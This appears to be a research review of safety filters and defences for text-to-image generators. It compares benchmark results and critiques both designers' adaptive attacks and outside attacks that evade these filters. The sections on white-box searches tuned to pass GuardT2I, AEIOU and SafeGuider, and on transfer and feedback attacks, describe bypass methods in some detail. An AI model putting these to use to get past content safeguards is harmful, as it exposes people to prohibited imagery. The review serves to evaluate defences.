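Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed GuardT2I, a filter that translates a prompt's encoding back into words and checks the translation. It is meant to catch prompts whose wording conceals what the generator will draw.

The translator is a language model with extra layers that feed the encoding into its predictions. To train it, Yang and colleagues ran 10 million captions of web pictures through the text encoder and had the model reconstruct each caption from its encoding. If a caption consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ and has the encoding e, training minimises

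−∑ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, e)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. This pushes the model to give a high probability to each correct token. The captions included sexual ones, so the model learned that vocabulary too, and the designers didn't need labelled or adversarial examples.

GuardT2I first checks the translation for any of 25 forbidden words. It then measures how similar the translation is in meaning to the original prompt, and blocks the prompt if the similarity is too low. In Yang and colleagues' examples, harmless prompts came back almost word for word, with similarities of 0.90 to 1.00, while adversarial prompts had similarities of 0.01 to 0.37. The two checks take about 0.06 seconds in total, compared with about 18 seconds to generate a picture on the same hardware, so the filter can run alongside the generator and stop it early.

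The similarity check detects prompts that conceal what they request. If a request is openly worded, a faithful translation will match it, so only the word list can catch it. The designers chose mainly sexual words for that list, so open requests for other kinds of content can pass. One failure they report is a prompt for a fake news picture of Donald Trump.

For the main test, Yang and colleagues replayed the four attack lists and 200 sexual prompts from I2P on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With GuardT2I's threshold set at 5% false positives, the average attack success rate was 11.68%. The rate ranged from 3.16% on Ring-A-Bell to 26.4% on the I2P prompts, which Yang and colleagues call adversarial although ordinary users wrote them. Three versions of concept erasure, tested on the same lists without a filter, had average attack success rates between 62% and 72%.

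The text of the paper gives the average success rate as 8.75%, but that is the result for P4D alone. The five figures in the paper's table average 11.68%. The text makes the same mistake with two other measures, giving 98.36% and 98.51% where the table's averages are 96.77% and 96.16%. The table also wrongly lists an average of 91.51% for OpenAI's moderation tool on the first of these two measures, where the six results average 90.51%. None of these corrections changes which filter came first.

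These figures measure GuardT2I's performance in 2024 against existing prompts. Even then, tests on fixed lists understated the filter's weakness. When Yang and colleagues adapted the MMA-Diffusion attack to GuardT2I, the attack's success rate rose from 10.2% to as much as 24%.

### How one filter's score varies

Yang and colleagues compared filters mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches against its false-positive rate, as the threshold moves from one extreme to the other. The area has a simple interpretation. If F(h) is the filter's score for a randomly chosen harmful prompt and F(b) its score for a randomly chosen harmless one, then

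AUROC = P(F(h) > F(b)) + ½ P(F(h) = F(b))

A perfect filter scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. The measure is convenient because researchers can compare two filters without first choosing a threshold.

The same filter can score very differently on different lists of prompts, and which filter scores higher can also change. On the SneakyPrompt list, OpenAI's moderation tool had an AUROC of 98.50%, compared with 81.89% for Microsoft's Azure moderator. On the MMA-Diffusion list, OpenAI's tool scored 73.02% and Microsoft's scored 90.66%.

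A filter with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the thresholds that matter in practice. GuardT2I had an AUROC of 98.36% on P4D, but to catch 95% of those prompts it would have had to block 41.67% of harmless ones. On MMA-Diffusion its AUROC was almost the same, 98.86%, but it would have had to block only 6.59% of harmless prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones. A small group of harmful prompts that the filter scores as harmless barely affects the AUROC, but an operator who wants to catch them has to accept many false alarms.

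In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison while testing their own filter. They ran eight existing filters on more than 35,000 prompts, including I2P, posts from the message board 4chan, and the output of five attacks. They used the released prompts for MMA-Diffusion and generated new ones for the other attacks with public code. The harmless prompts were about 25,000 captions of ordinary photographs. The last column of the table shows the share of harmful prompts each filter caught with its threshold set to allow 1% false positives.

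| Filter | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 86.2% | 49.7% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 73.3% | 43.1% |
| GuardT2I | 91.6% | 34.9% |
| Detoxify | 72.3% | 33.4% |
| AWS Comprehend | 71.4% | 29.8% |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 76.3% | 29.2% |
| Aliyun Text Moderation | 58.6% | 18.0% |
| Latent Guard | 75.8% | 16.9% |

GuardT2I had the best AUROC of the eight filters but came third at a 1% false positive rate, where it caught about 35% of harmful prompts. The threshold was stricter than in the 2024 results and the mixture of prompts was different, so the two findings don't conflict. A little under half of the harmful prompts came from I2P, and six of the eight filters caught a smaller share of these than of any attack's prompts. At its normal threshold, OpenAI's tool caught between 61% and 70% of the prompts from each attack, but at most 6% of those from I2P.

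This is surprising, because the attackers were trying to produce harmful images and most I2P users weren't. One possible explanation is that optimised text is easy to tell from harmless prompts, which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' measurements. Another is that many I2P prompts are harmless, which researchers checked by hand for a later benchmark.

### JailbreakDiffBench

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, ICCV 2025) is meant to give researchers a common test with better labels. Jin, Weng and colleagues first had people relabel the prompts in I2P. The annotators classed 36.3% of them as safe or irrelevant, 35.1% as copyright problems and 10.2% as disinformation. Copyright was a category missing from I2P's original labels. Only about 18% of the prompts were placed in categories such as violence, hate or sexual content. Sexual prompts made up 2.6% of the list, compared with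 17.7% under the original labels.

I2P was meant to test the pictures that prompts produce, which partly answers this objection. Schramowski and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion sometimes drew inappropriate pictures from prompts that seemed harmless, so a prompt can look safe and still belong in I2P. But the relabelling makes a low score on I2P much weaker evidence against a filter that sees only the text.

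After similar checks on six other sources, Jin and colleagues kept 3,750 harmful prompts. They added 10,000 harmless prompts by real users and 2,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion. The filters ranged from a word list to general language models:

- The word list caught 15.6% of the harmful prompts.
- OpenAI's moderation tool caught 43.8% with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%.
- GPT-4o caught the most, 90.8%, but wrongly flagged 54.8% of harmless prompts.
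- The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught 84.0% with 13.8% false positives. Showing it some worked examples changed these figures to 76.6% and 6.7%, which gave it the highest accuracy of any filter in the test.

Several filters again did better on attack prompts than on ordinary ones. NSFW-text-classifier caught 98% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts but only 65% of requests involving illegal activity. Half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts were tidied versions that read more like normal text, and every filter except the word list caught fewer of those. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 99.1% to 87.5%. A filter's success on the original prompts may therefore depend partly on their unnatural wording, which a later attacker could avoid.

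The benchmark also tests image checkers on about 6,000 harmless and 5,400 prohibited pictures from ten generators. GPT-4o caught the most prohibited pictures, 86.4%, with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. MultiHeaded caught 53.5% and Q16 caught 41.0%, both with more false positives than GPT-4o. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 4.0%, though its false-positive rate was also very low.

Jin and colleagues combined two filters, with GPT-4o-mini screening the prompts and MultiHeaded screening the pictures, and tried five published attacks on 400 harmful requests. Two of the attacks had bypass rates of around 50% or more on all seven generators in the results, but their attack success rates were between 1.75% and 8.25%. The success rates of the other three attacks didn't exceed 8.25% either, and Ring-A-Bell's stayed below 1%. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the automatic judge about which pictures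 were harmful.

The attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but Jin and colleagues do not report redesigning any of them for this pair of filters. The filters would also block harmless requests. By their measurements, GPT-4o-mini alone would block nearly one in seven.

### Defence papers in 2026

Researchers were still using the old lists in 2026. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), for example, uses 404 prompts from Lexica, 500 from 4chan and 220 from I2P, all taken from collections in earlier papers. Two defence papers from the same year used such lists to produce quite different amounts of evidence. Neither defence is a filter, but the designers tested them in much the same way as filters are tested.

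In *DiSCO*, Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026) propose a method that adds words to the end of a prompt to steer the generator away from prohibited content. The method acts only if a checker flags the first picture. They replayed 1,439 released prompts from Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D and a similar attack called UnlearnDiffAtk on eight systems, four of which already used concept erasure or a related defence. The method reduced the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%.

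NudeNet both triggered DiSCO and checked the final picture for nudity. If it missed nudity in the first picture, the attempt counted as safe with or without DiSCO, and if it missed nudity in the second, the attempt counted as a success for DiSCO. People labeled the example pictures that guide the choice of words, which reduced one source of bias.

One experiment tested DiSCO against a newer attack called APT, rather than only on the old lists. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, APT raised the share of sexual I2P prompts that produced nudity from 24.5% to 38.5%, and applying DiSCO to the resulting prompts lowered it to 12.9%. This is a useful test on new prompts, but it doesn't include an attacker who knows about DiSCO and looks for prompts that still work after DiSCO has added its words.

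Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, alter the generator's attention layers while it produces an image. They tested this on a version of the open model FLUX.1 modified to produce explicit pictures. The share of pictures with nudity fell from 56.3% to 39.6% on the I2P prompts and from 81.5% to 70.5% on the SneakyPrompt prompts. They also used the MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk lists. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might find and exploit the method's weaknesses, but leave this to future work as "not the topic of this work". Their results can therefore be used to compare the method with other defences on known prompts, but provide little evidence of how well it would resist someone trying to defeat it.

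### Uses and distortions

Testing a text filter on a fixed list of a few thousand prompts takes minutes or hours, while the longer version of the adaptive attack on GuardT2I took about half an hour for each prompt. Testers can also use the same prompts on every filter, so a difference in results can't come from one tester having worked harder than another. Developers can rerun a list after each update to check that an old weakness hasn't returned. A bad result is also informative, because a filter that fails on prompts anyone can download will not stop a determined attacker.

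Comparing results requires some care because researchers sometimes use one name for different sets of prompts. The SneakyPrompt list in *DiSCO* consists of 181 plain requests that GPT-4 wrote as starting material for the attack, while Wang and colleagues use the same name for the prompts that the attack produced.

The age of the prompt lists is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues ran the released lists on four undefended open generators, and many prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed on its successors. The figures below are attack success rates.

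| Collection | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 76.7% | 21.2% | 5.4% | 11.9% |
| P4D | 34.1% | 22.6% | 8.9% | 18.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 89.5% | 86.3% | 45.3% | 93.7% |

Even with a filter that blocked nothing, Stable Diffusion 3 would show an attack success rate of only 5.4% on the MMA-Diffusion list. Readers can detect this only if the paper also gives the rate without the filter. Not all lists lose effectiveness on newer generators at the same rate, and Ring-A-Bell worked slightly better on Flux than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wang and colleagues also warn that prompt collections can lose their effect as generators change.

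Overlap between training and test data can make a filter look better than it is. Wang and colleagues trained their own filter on 2,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool as the test prompts, and it flagged more than 96% of I2P. If Jin and colleagues' annotators were right that 36.3% of I2P is safe or irrelevant, the filter must have flagged roughly nine in ten of those safe or irrelevant prompts. It may have learned partly to distinguish I2P's style from that of photograph captions, which would help in this test but not in a real service. A version trained without any attack prompts did almost as well, but its training data still included I2P.

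Designers can also fit a filter to a list without training on it. Three of GuardT2I's five authors had helped create MMA-Diffusion, so they knew that attack well when they designed the filter. Its result on MMA-Diffusion is therefore weaker evidence of how it handles attacks they had never seen. The problem grows as lists get older, since any developer can now consult them while building a filter.

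The last distortion comes from how researchers select the prompts. The released MMA-Diffusion prompts, for instance, are ones that succeeded in the original experiments. Some will have succeeded partly by luck, so the success rate is likely to drop when anything changes, whether or not the change is a good defence. *DiSCO* gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Zhang and colleagues took 340 prompts that had just produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the starting success rate was 100%. Adding words without searching for good ones lowered it to 73.2%, while adding words chosen by DiSCO lowered it to 63.1%.

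The way prompts are selected can also lower a filter's score. Brack and colleagues kept 1,100 prompts from I2P, none of which Midjourney's word list blocked. That list would therefore score zero on them, even though it would have blocked a third of the full I2P collection.

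## Adaptive tests of prompt filters by their own designers

Some designers attack their own filters instead of relying only on published prompts. They know exactly how the filter works, so they can design an attack specifically for it. But they also have an interest in the filter succeeding, and they seldom try more than one or two attacks. In five such tests published between 2024 and 2026, the highest attack success rates ranged from almost zero to 28%. Several of the designers argue that the rates are low because a prompt that has changed enough to pass the filter has lost the meaning that made it harmful.

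### How AEIOU scores a prompt

AEIOU, the filter designed by Wang and colleagues, uses the text encoder's intermediate results. The encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which extract different information from the words, and the layer mixes their outputs before passing them on. Wang and colleagues plotted the heads' separate outputs and found that some heads distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones more clearly than the encoder's final output did. One head distinguished violent and hateful prompts from harmless ones but not sexual prompts, while another worked for sexual and hateful prompts but not violent ones.

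For each head, the method finds the direction along which harmful and harmless training prompts differ most, relative to the spread within each group. If μ₁ is the head's average output for harmful prompts, μ₀ its average for harmless ones and S a measure of the spread, the direction is

u = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical technique. A new prompt's score on that head is the extent of its output c in the direction u, and the filter averages this over all N heads in the encoder:

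F(p) = (1/N) × the sum over all heads of (c · u) / ‖u‖

The system blocks the prompt if F(p) exceeds a threshold, which the designers chose to maximize the F1 score on the training prompts. With Stable Diffusion's encoder, the check takes 0.64 milliseconds per prompt. After training on only ten prompts, half of them harmless, the filter caught 91.7% of harmful prompts with a false-positive rate of 2.8%.

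AEIOU flagged 99.89% of the released MMA-Diffusion prompts when trained on the full training set, and 99.11% when trained without any attack prompts. The fully trained version had a false-positive rate of 0.85%.

### The attacks on AEIOU

For the adaptive tests, Wang and colleagues installed the filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran two attacks, each on 100 target prompts. An attack succeeded on a target only if the system produced a prohibited picture. Three people judged the pictures by majority vote, and a classifier also labelled them. For comparison, the team attacked a generator with only a basic check for sensitive words and another that used Erased Stable Diffusion, a form of concept erasure. The table gives the success rates by human judgement. The classifier's figures were at most four percentage points higher.

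| Defence | Query-based attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Word check only | 46% | 75% |
| Concept erasure | 5% | 10% |
| AEIOU | 0% | 28% |
| AEIOU and concept erasure | 0% | 0% |
| AEIOU after retraining | 0% | 6% |
| Retrained AEIOU and concept erasure | 0% | 0% |

The white-box attacker had a copy of the text encoder and knew how AEIOU worked. Wang and colleagues started from the MMA-Diffusion attack, which searches for a prompt whose encoding matches that of a prohibited request. They added the requirement that the prompt score below AEIOU's threshold. This attack succeeded on 28 of the 100 targets, compared with 75 when only the word check was in place.

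The filter flagged 99.89% of existing prompts, and the attack found a prompt that worked for 28% of targets. These figures do not show that detection fell from 99.89% to 72%, because the attack could consider many wordings for each target, and some of the 72 failures may have passed the filter and produced an acceptable picture. Wang and colleagues do not report how many did.

The two figures can still be compared indirectly. A blocked prompt produces no picture, so at most 0.11% of the fixed prompts could have succeeded against the filtered system. Every success in the adaptive test required a prompt that passed the filter, so the attack got a harmful prompt through for at least 28% of its targets, which shows a much larger weakness than the fixed test did.

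The query-based attack, which sees only the system's responses, never succeeded against AEIOU in 100 attempts. Wang and colleagues used the search from *SneakyPrompt* and describe no changes to it, so this was a general attack run against a new filter. They attribute its failure to how few words it changes, which leaves the prompt's overall meaning intact. If so, the result mostly reflects a limitation of that search, and a different search with the same access might do better. The result is also compatible with a true success rate of around 3%.

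Wang and colleagues point out that their white-box attack needs nearly 50 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with less than 10 for the original, because it has to track every attention head. This would deter someone working on a home computer, but not anyone able to rent a larger machine. The attacker can do the whole search offline before sending any prompts to the service.

### Adding erasure and retraining the filter

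When Wang and colleagues combined AEIOU with concept erasure, neither attack succeeded on any target. They do not describe changing the white-box attack to account for the erasure. They tuned it to the text encoder and the filter, but Erased Stable Diffusion alters the part of the generator that draws the picture, and this attacker had no copy of that part. The attack on the combined system was therefore adaptive only with respect to the filter.

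A low figure was likely in any case, because erasure alone had cut the white-box attack's success rate from 75% to 10%. If it had cut the 28 successes against AEIOU in the same proportion, about four would have remained. The observed zero is somewhat better, perhaps because prompts that evade AEIOU match their targets less closely and so are easier for erasure to suppress.

Attacks designed to get around erasure do much better against it. When Qi and colleagues tested Erased Stable Diffusion on prompts from two such attacks, about 78% of the P4D prompts and 85% of the sexual Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity. An attack designed against both the erasure and the filter might still fail, but nobody has run one on this combination, so the 0% comes from a partly adaptive test.

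Wang and colleagues also retrained AEIOU after adding 25 prompts that had beaten it to the training data, each with 50 times the normal weight. The white-box attack's success rate then fell from 28% to 6%. By the 2018 standard of Athalye and colleagues, the retrained filter should be tested with a new adaptive attack. Wang and colleagues imply that they reran the attack on the retrained filter, but they do not say so. If they only replayed the earlier prompts, the 6% would mainly show that the filter had learned to recognise those prompts.

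They also do not say whether the 25 prompts came from the same 100 targets. The attack had succeeded on 28 of those targets, so they would have been a convenient source. If they did, the filter had been trained on successful prompts for a quarter of the test targets before the second test. A clean test would use new targets and tune the attack to the new weights. Ideally, it would also repeat the cycle of retraining and attack several times to see whether the success rate keeps falling or the attacker keeps finding new gaps.

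### SafeGuider and the product of two rates

Qi and colleagues reported a much lower figure for SafeGuider, the filter that scores only the end marker's row of the encoding. SafeGuider sends prompts that score as safe to the generator unchanged. It removes words from the others until the remaining text scores as safe but still resembles the original in meaning, and the generator uses that text instead. To succeed in the adaptive test, a prompt had to score as safe without any words removed and produce an image in which NudeNet detected nudity.

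The attacker knew everything about the generator and the filter. Qi and colleagues began with the P4D prompts, which succeeded 87.22% of the time on the undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.46% of the time with SafeGuider in place. They then adapted the MMA-Diffusion attack to pursue two goals at once, producing harmful content and obtaining a safe score, and varied the weight on each. They calculated success as

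attack success rate = bypass rate × share of passing prompts that produce a prohibited picture

When the search optimized only for harmful content, the attack success rate stayed at 0.46%. When it optimized only for evasion, the bypass rate rose to 7.34%, but only 13.33% of the prompts that passed produced nudity, so the attack success rate was 0.98%. Weighting the two goals equally gave the highest attack success rate, 1.84%.

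The product is the right quantity to report, but its two factors are easy to misread. Qi and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a set of 218 prompts, in which case 0.46% is one prompt, 1.84% is four and 7.34% is 16. At the start, one prompt passed and it was harmful, so the second factor, the share of passing prompts that were harmful, was 100%. With evasion as the only goal, about 16 passed and two were harmful, so the share fell to about an eighth even though the number of successes had doubled. The share can fall because many more harmless prompts pass, so a fall doesn't show that any harmful prompt became harmless.

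The evasion-only run also gives reason to doubt the search. An attacker who only needs to pass the filter has an easy task, because almost any harmless prompt will do. SafeGuider wrongly flagged only 0.15% of one set of ordinary captions and 0.70% of another. Yet the search, which had full knowledge of the filter and no need to preserve the harmful content, got fewer than one prompt in 13 through. Unless Qi and colleagues allowed it to alter only a small part of each prompt, a restriction they do not mention, the search failed at a trivial task. Research on image classifiers uses a similar check, in which an attacker with no limit on changes should always succeed.

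Qi and colleagues started the adaptive search from P4D prompts, which may have contributed to this result. P4D was one of the lists that SafeGuider handled best. In their own fixed tests, the filter missed 0.46% of P4D prompts, but 2.78% of SneakyPrompt's and 5.48% of the sexual prompts in I2P. P4D prompts contain optimised text that is easy to tell apart from ordinary language, so a search that starts from one has to change the prompt more before the filter accepts it.

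Qi and colleagues tried two other attacks. The first added extra end markers to the prompt, a technique borrowed from attacks on language models, and left the success rate at 0.46%. They attribute this to differences between the two kinds of network. The second replaced the one row of the encoding that SafeGuider checks with the corresponding row from a harmless prompt. This got past the filter, but it requires editing the encoding directly. Qi and colleagues argue that no text would produce such a mismatched encoding because the encoder computes all the rows together, but they do not report searching for text that comes close.

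### GuardT2I with a longer search

Yang and colleagues used almost the same design a year earlier to test GuardT2I, the filter that translates a prompt's encoding back into words. They too adapted MMA-Diffusion and gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. They ran the attack on 100 prompts with six weights on evading the filter. The success rate is again the product of the other two columns.

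| Weight on evasion | Bypass rate | Passing prompts that produced a prohibited picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 33% | 36.0% | 12% |
| | 47% | 25.5% | 12% |
| | 51% | 25.5% | 13% |
| | 62% | 25.8% | 16% |
| | 70% | 18.8% | 13% |
| Highest | 71% | 12.7% | 9% |

Here, up to 71% of the search's prompts evaded the filter. The results also show the trade-off, since between the lowest weight and the highest, the bypass rate more than doubled while the share of harmful pictures fell by about two thirds. The success rate peaked at 16% at an intermediate weight. Yang and colleagues add that the successful prompts tended to produce poorer pictures.

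Yang and colleagues then doubled the number of search steps, and the highest success rate rose to 24%. The filter was the same in both runs, so the increase came from the longer search. They do not report an even longer run, so it is not known where the rate would level off.

Two details of the test may have lowered the figure. The attack was tuned only to pass GuardT2I's similarity check, not to keep forbidden words out of the translation. The test also used Stable Diffusion's own image checker to measure success, so any prohibited picture that the checker missed counted as a failed attack.

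### Two defences inside the generator

Two other teams ran adaptive tests on their own defences, which steer the generator instead of filtering out prompts. The same questions apply to these tests.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, looked for the attention heads through which prohibited content enters the picture. These heads belong to the generator, while those used by AEIOU belong to the text encoder. About a tenth of the heads they examined accounted for nearly 70% of the effect. For each of the heads it selects, AEGIS stores a reference output a from a plainly prohibited prompt. When the generator draws something new, the method shifts the head's output v away from that reference:

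new v = v − α × ω × ‖v‖ × a/‖a‖

The constant α sets the overall strength of the shift. The factor ω runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the similarity between v and a, so content that does not resemble the reference stays unchanged.

Huang and colleagues tested AEGIS against an attacker who knew which heads it used. The attacker searched for changes to part of the prompt's internal representation that would weaken those heads' response while keeping the whole representation close to the original prompt. The success rate was near zero at every weighting of the two goals they tried. As they put more weight on evasion, the heads responded less, but the prompts drifted sharply from their original meaning. They conclude that the attacker can avoid triggering the defence but cannot then recover the prohibited content.

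This conclusion depends on what the altered prompts produce with AEGIS switched off, which Huang and colleagues do not report. The near-zero rate is to the defence's credit only if those prompts would otherwise have produced prohibited pictures. The attack may instead have ruined its own prompts, so that they produced harmless pictures with or without AEGIS. The fixed tests give some reason to suspect this. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 9% of Ring-A-Bell prompts still produced pictures that the judge flagged for nudity, although they were not designed to beat AEGIS, and an attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well.

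The near-zero result may also not hold for other generators. On the newer FLUX.1, AEGIS reduced the success rate of transferred, non-adaptive Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity from 86.3% to 47.8%. Huang and colleagues report no adaptive attack on that model.

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, trained a protective vector v* that steers the generator towards safe content. A small network called the gate estimates how harmful each prompt is, as a number γ between 0 and 1, and the system puts γ × v* in front of the prompt's encoding. Harmful prompts therefore get the vector at nearly full strength, and harmless ones get almost none of it.

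In one adaptive test, the attacker interfered with the training of the protective vector, which raised the share of unsafe pictures from 6.25% to 9.13%. In the other, the attacker made small changes to the prompt's encoding to mislead the gate, and the share rose to 11.00%. The gate's accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 99.1% to 69.6%, and its average estimate for them fell from 0.99 to 0.59. The system still applied the protective vector at more than half strength on average, which helps explain why the share of unsafe pictures did not rise further.

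An ordinary user could not carry out either attack, because users can supply text but cannot edit encodings or take part in training. The 11% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on what users could achieve, because there may be no text that produces the altered encodings, and a user can write a completely different prompt. The second attack was also designed to make the gate wrong in general. It lowered the gate's accuracy on harmless prompts from 93.0% to 81.5%, which does not help someone who wants a prohibited picture. Jing and colleagues have shown that the defence depends heavily on the gate, but their test provides little evidence about how easily someone could fool the gate with words.

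### Does evading the filter remove the harm?

Most of these papers describe a conflict between the attacker's two goals, producing a harmful picture and evading the filter. Yang and colleagues argue that a prompt that beats GuardT2I has to carry a harmful meaning for the generator and also resemble its own translation, which would state that meaning openly. Qi and colleagues argue more generally that the attacker has "inherently conflicting objectives", because producing a harmful picture requires harmful meaning in the encoding and evading the filter requires removing it.

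This argument is most convincing for a filter that checks everything the generator works from. Stable Diffusion draws from the encoding of the prompt alone, so rewording a prompt can help the attacker only if it changes the encoding. If the filter blocks every encoding that leads to a prohibited picture, no prompt can succeed, however long the attacker searches.

An adaptive test is supposed to find out whether the filter blocks all of these encodings. A designer who says an attack failed because the goals conflict is assuming that the filter recognises harmful encodings everywhere, including far from its training examples. SafeGuider also checks only one of the 77 rows of the encoding that the generator uses, and swapping that row was enough to get past the filter. Qi and colleagues also suggest attaching SafeGuider to other generators by encoding the prompt separately with CLIP. If such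 a generator uses a different encoder, the filter no longer checks any of the numbers that guide the drawing.

The trade-offs that the designers measured do not show whether a filter withstands adaptive attacks, because any useful filter, even one that attackers beat most of the time, can force them to accept a worse match to the target. An attack still succeeds if the match is good enough to produce a prohibited picture. The successful prompts against AEIOU had an average similarity to their targets of 0.885, compared with 0.932 for those against the word check, but they still produced pictures that people judged prohibited.

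Those 28 successes show that the two goals were compatible for at least 28 of the targets. The retraining supports this reading, because the 25 added prompts had harmful encodings that AEIOU had scored as safe. The filter's boundary was therefore misplaced, and moving it made the attacker's task harder. How strongly the two goals conflict thus depends on the version of the filter. It also depends on how long the search runs, since GuardT2I's figure rose by half when Yang and colleagues extended the same search.

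The white-box tests of AEIOU, GuardT2I and SafeGuider all adapted MMA-Diffusion, so their results do not independently confirm one another. If that method tends to lose a prompt's harmful content as it moves towards the filter's safe region, every test that uses it will show the same trade-off. The version used on AEIOU stopped lowering the filter's score once a prompt was safely below the threshold and returned to matching the target. The versions used on the other two filters, as their designers describe them, had no such stopping point and could keep losing harmful content while lowering the score further than evasion required. This may partly explain the attack's higher success rate against AEIOU, although the filters are too different for a direct comparison.

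Huang and colleagues tested the argument another way, by running SafeGuider on prompts in ordinary, innocent-sounding language that lead the generator to draw something that looks prohibited. Nobody had tuned these prompts, which they call visual synonyms, to SafeGuider. With the filter in place, 37% still produced pictures that the judge flagged for nudity, compared with 98% on the undefended generator. For violence, the rate was 11%, compared with 65%. If these figures are even roughly right, a prompt that the filter rates as harmless can still produce a prohibited picture, without the attacker having to overcome any trade-off.

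The 37% is probably an overestimate. The judge counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as violations, and these made up just over half of all individual detections on the undefended generator for this set of prompts. SafeGuider also redraws the prompts it catches, so some flagged pictures may come from this second step, after the filter had correctly recognised the prompt. Jing and colleagues, using a different judge and four categories of ordinary harmful prompts, found that 8.33% of SafeGuider's pictures were unsafe. Both figures are well above the 1.84% from the adaptive attack. The measurements are not strictly comparable, but prompts written without regard to a filter should not succeed more often than prompts tuned to beat it.

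The goals probably do conflict, in that good filters make attacks harder and spoil some of the results. But these tests don't show that the conflict is strong enough to protect a filter from a better search, and the successful attacks on AEIOU and GuardT2I show that the goals can sometimes be met together.

### Signs of a weak test

A reader can often judge an adaptive test without knowing how to improve the attack. The table lists three things to check in the four papers that tested attacks on prompts or their representations while a finished defence was running. It omits PromptSafe because its attacks altered the system itself or the input to its gate.

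| Defence | Adaptive attacks | Targets | Success of the attack without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEIOU | 2 | 100 for each attack | 46% and 75%, with a word check |
| GuardT2I | 1 | 100 | Not reported |
| SafeGuider | 2, and one that no user could carry out | About 218 | 87% for the starting prompts, not reported for the adapted ones |
| AEGIS | 1 | Not stated | Not reported |

Relying on one attack is risky because its failures may share a cause. If Wang and colleagues had run only the query-based attack, they would have reported that AEIOU reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 46% to zero. The white-box attack on the same filter succeeded 28% of the time. SafeGuider's two attacks had more similar results, as both began with the same prompts and neither succeeded more than a handful of times.

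Using a small number of targets makes low rates uncertain and limits the range of content tested. SafeGuider's adaptive test covered only nudity, though the filter is meant to stop seven kinds of harmful content. Its fixed-prompt results for violence and hate don't show how well it resists adaptive attacks in those categories, because the attacker in those tests did not respond to the filter.

The last column matters most for interpreting a near-zero result. An attack that fails against a defended system should be shown to work when the defence is off, or at least weaker. In *PromptSafe*, besides their adaptive tests, Jing and colleagues tried two published jailbreak methods that hardly worked even with the defence off. The defence cut their success rates from 13.75% to 1.25% and from 8.40% to 0.42%. In the same paper, ordinary sexual prompts produced unsafe pictures 72.64% of the time on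 the undefended generator.

Designers could add such checks with little extra work. They could run the adapted prompts with the defence switched off, as Huang and colleagues did with their fixed prompts. They could also raise the filter's threshold in steps and confirm that the attack's success rises back towards its undefended level. When evasion is the attack's only goal, almost every prompt should pass the filter, and a longer search should eventually stop finding new successes. Only Yang and colleagues report trying a longer search.

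## Outside tests of prompt filters and layered systems

Outside testers attack filters that somebody else designed. They usually cannot inspect the filter, so they work from the system's responses or prepare their prompts without contacting the system. They still often report much higher success rates than the designers do. The best outside attack on GuardT2I succeeded 82% of the time, while the highest success rate in its designers' adaptive test was 24%. Outsiders also have an interest in the results, because most of the studies below introduce a new attack, which looks more impressive if existing filters and rival attacks look weak.

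### Transfer and feedback

A transfer attack involves no trial and error on the target. In a feedback-guided attack, the attacker submits a prompt and chooses the next one based on whether the system accepts or refuses it. An acceptance is more informative than a refusal because it also yields a picture.

*Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested an attack in which the attacker prepares prompts without querying the target. Across six combinations of prompt filter and generator, its average success rate was 29.2% according to one automatic judge and 33.3% according to another. Such attacks are a particular problem for operators, who get no warning from a run of failed attempts. The attack's success also shows that other systems share the filter's weakness, since the attacker found it without querying the filter.

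A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence. Against one text classifier, the six attacks that Li and colleagues compared had bypass rates from 2.7% to 75.3%, so a tester who chose the weakest would have thought the filter almost unbeatable. The generator also affects the result. With the same filter, the attack with the 75.3% bypass rate succeeded 42.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 25.3% on version 3.5 and 18.7% on the XL version. Many transfer tests also move prompts only between closely related systems. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had based most attacks and defences on Stable Diffusion.

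A feedback-guided test shows whether an attacker can use the filter's responses to find a gap, and how many attempts that takes. If the attack fails, that is better evidence for the filter than a failed transfer attack, provided the responses contained information the search could use. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) describes an attack that succeeded less often when Stable Diffusion's image checker was on. The paper attributes the drop to the attack's design, because the attack learns from finished images and gets no information from refusals. A low success rate for such an attack partly reflects this limitation.

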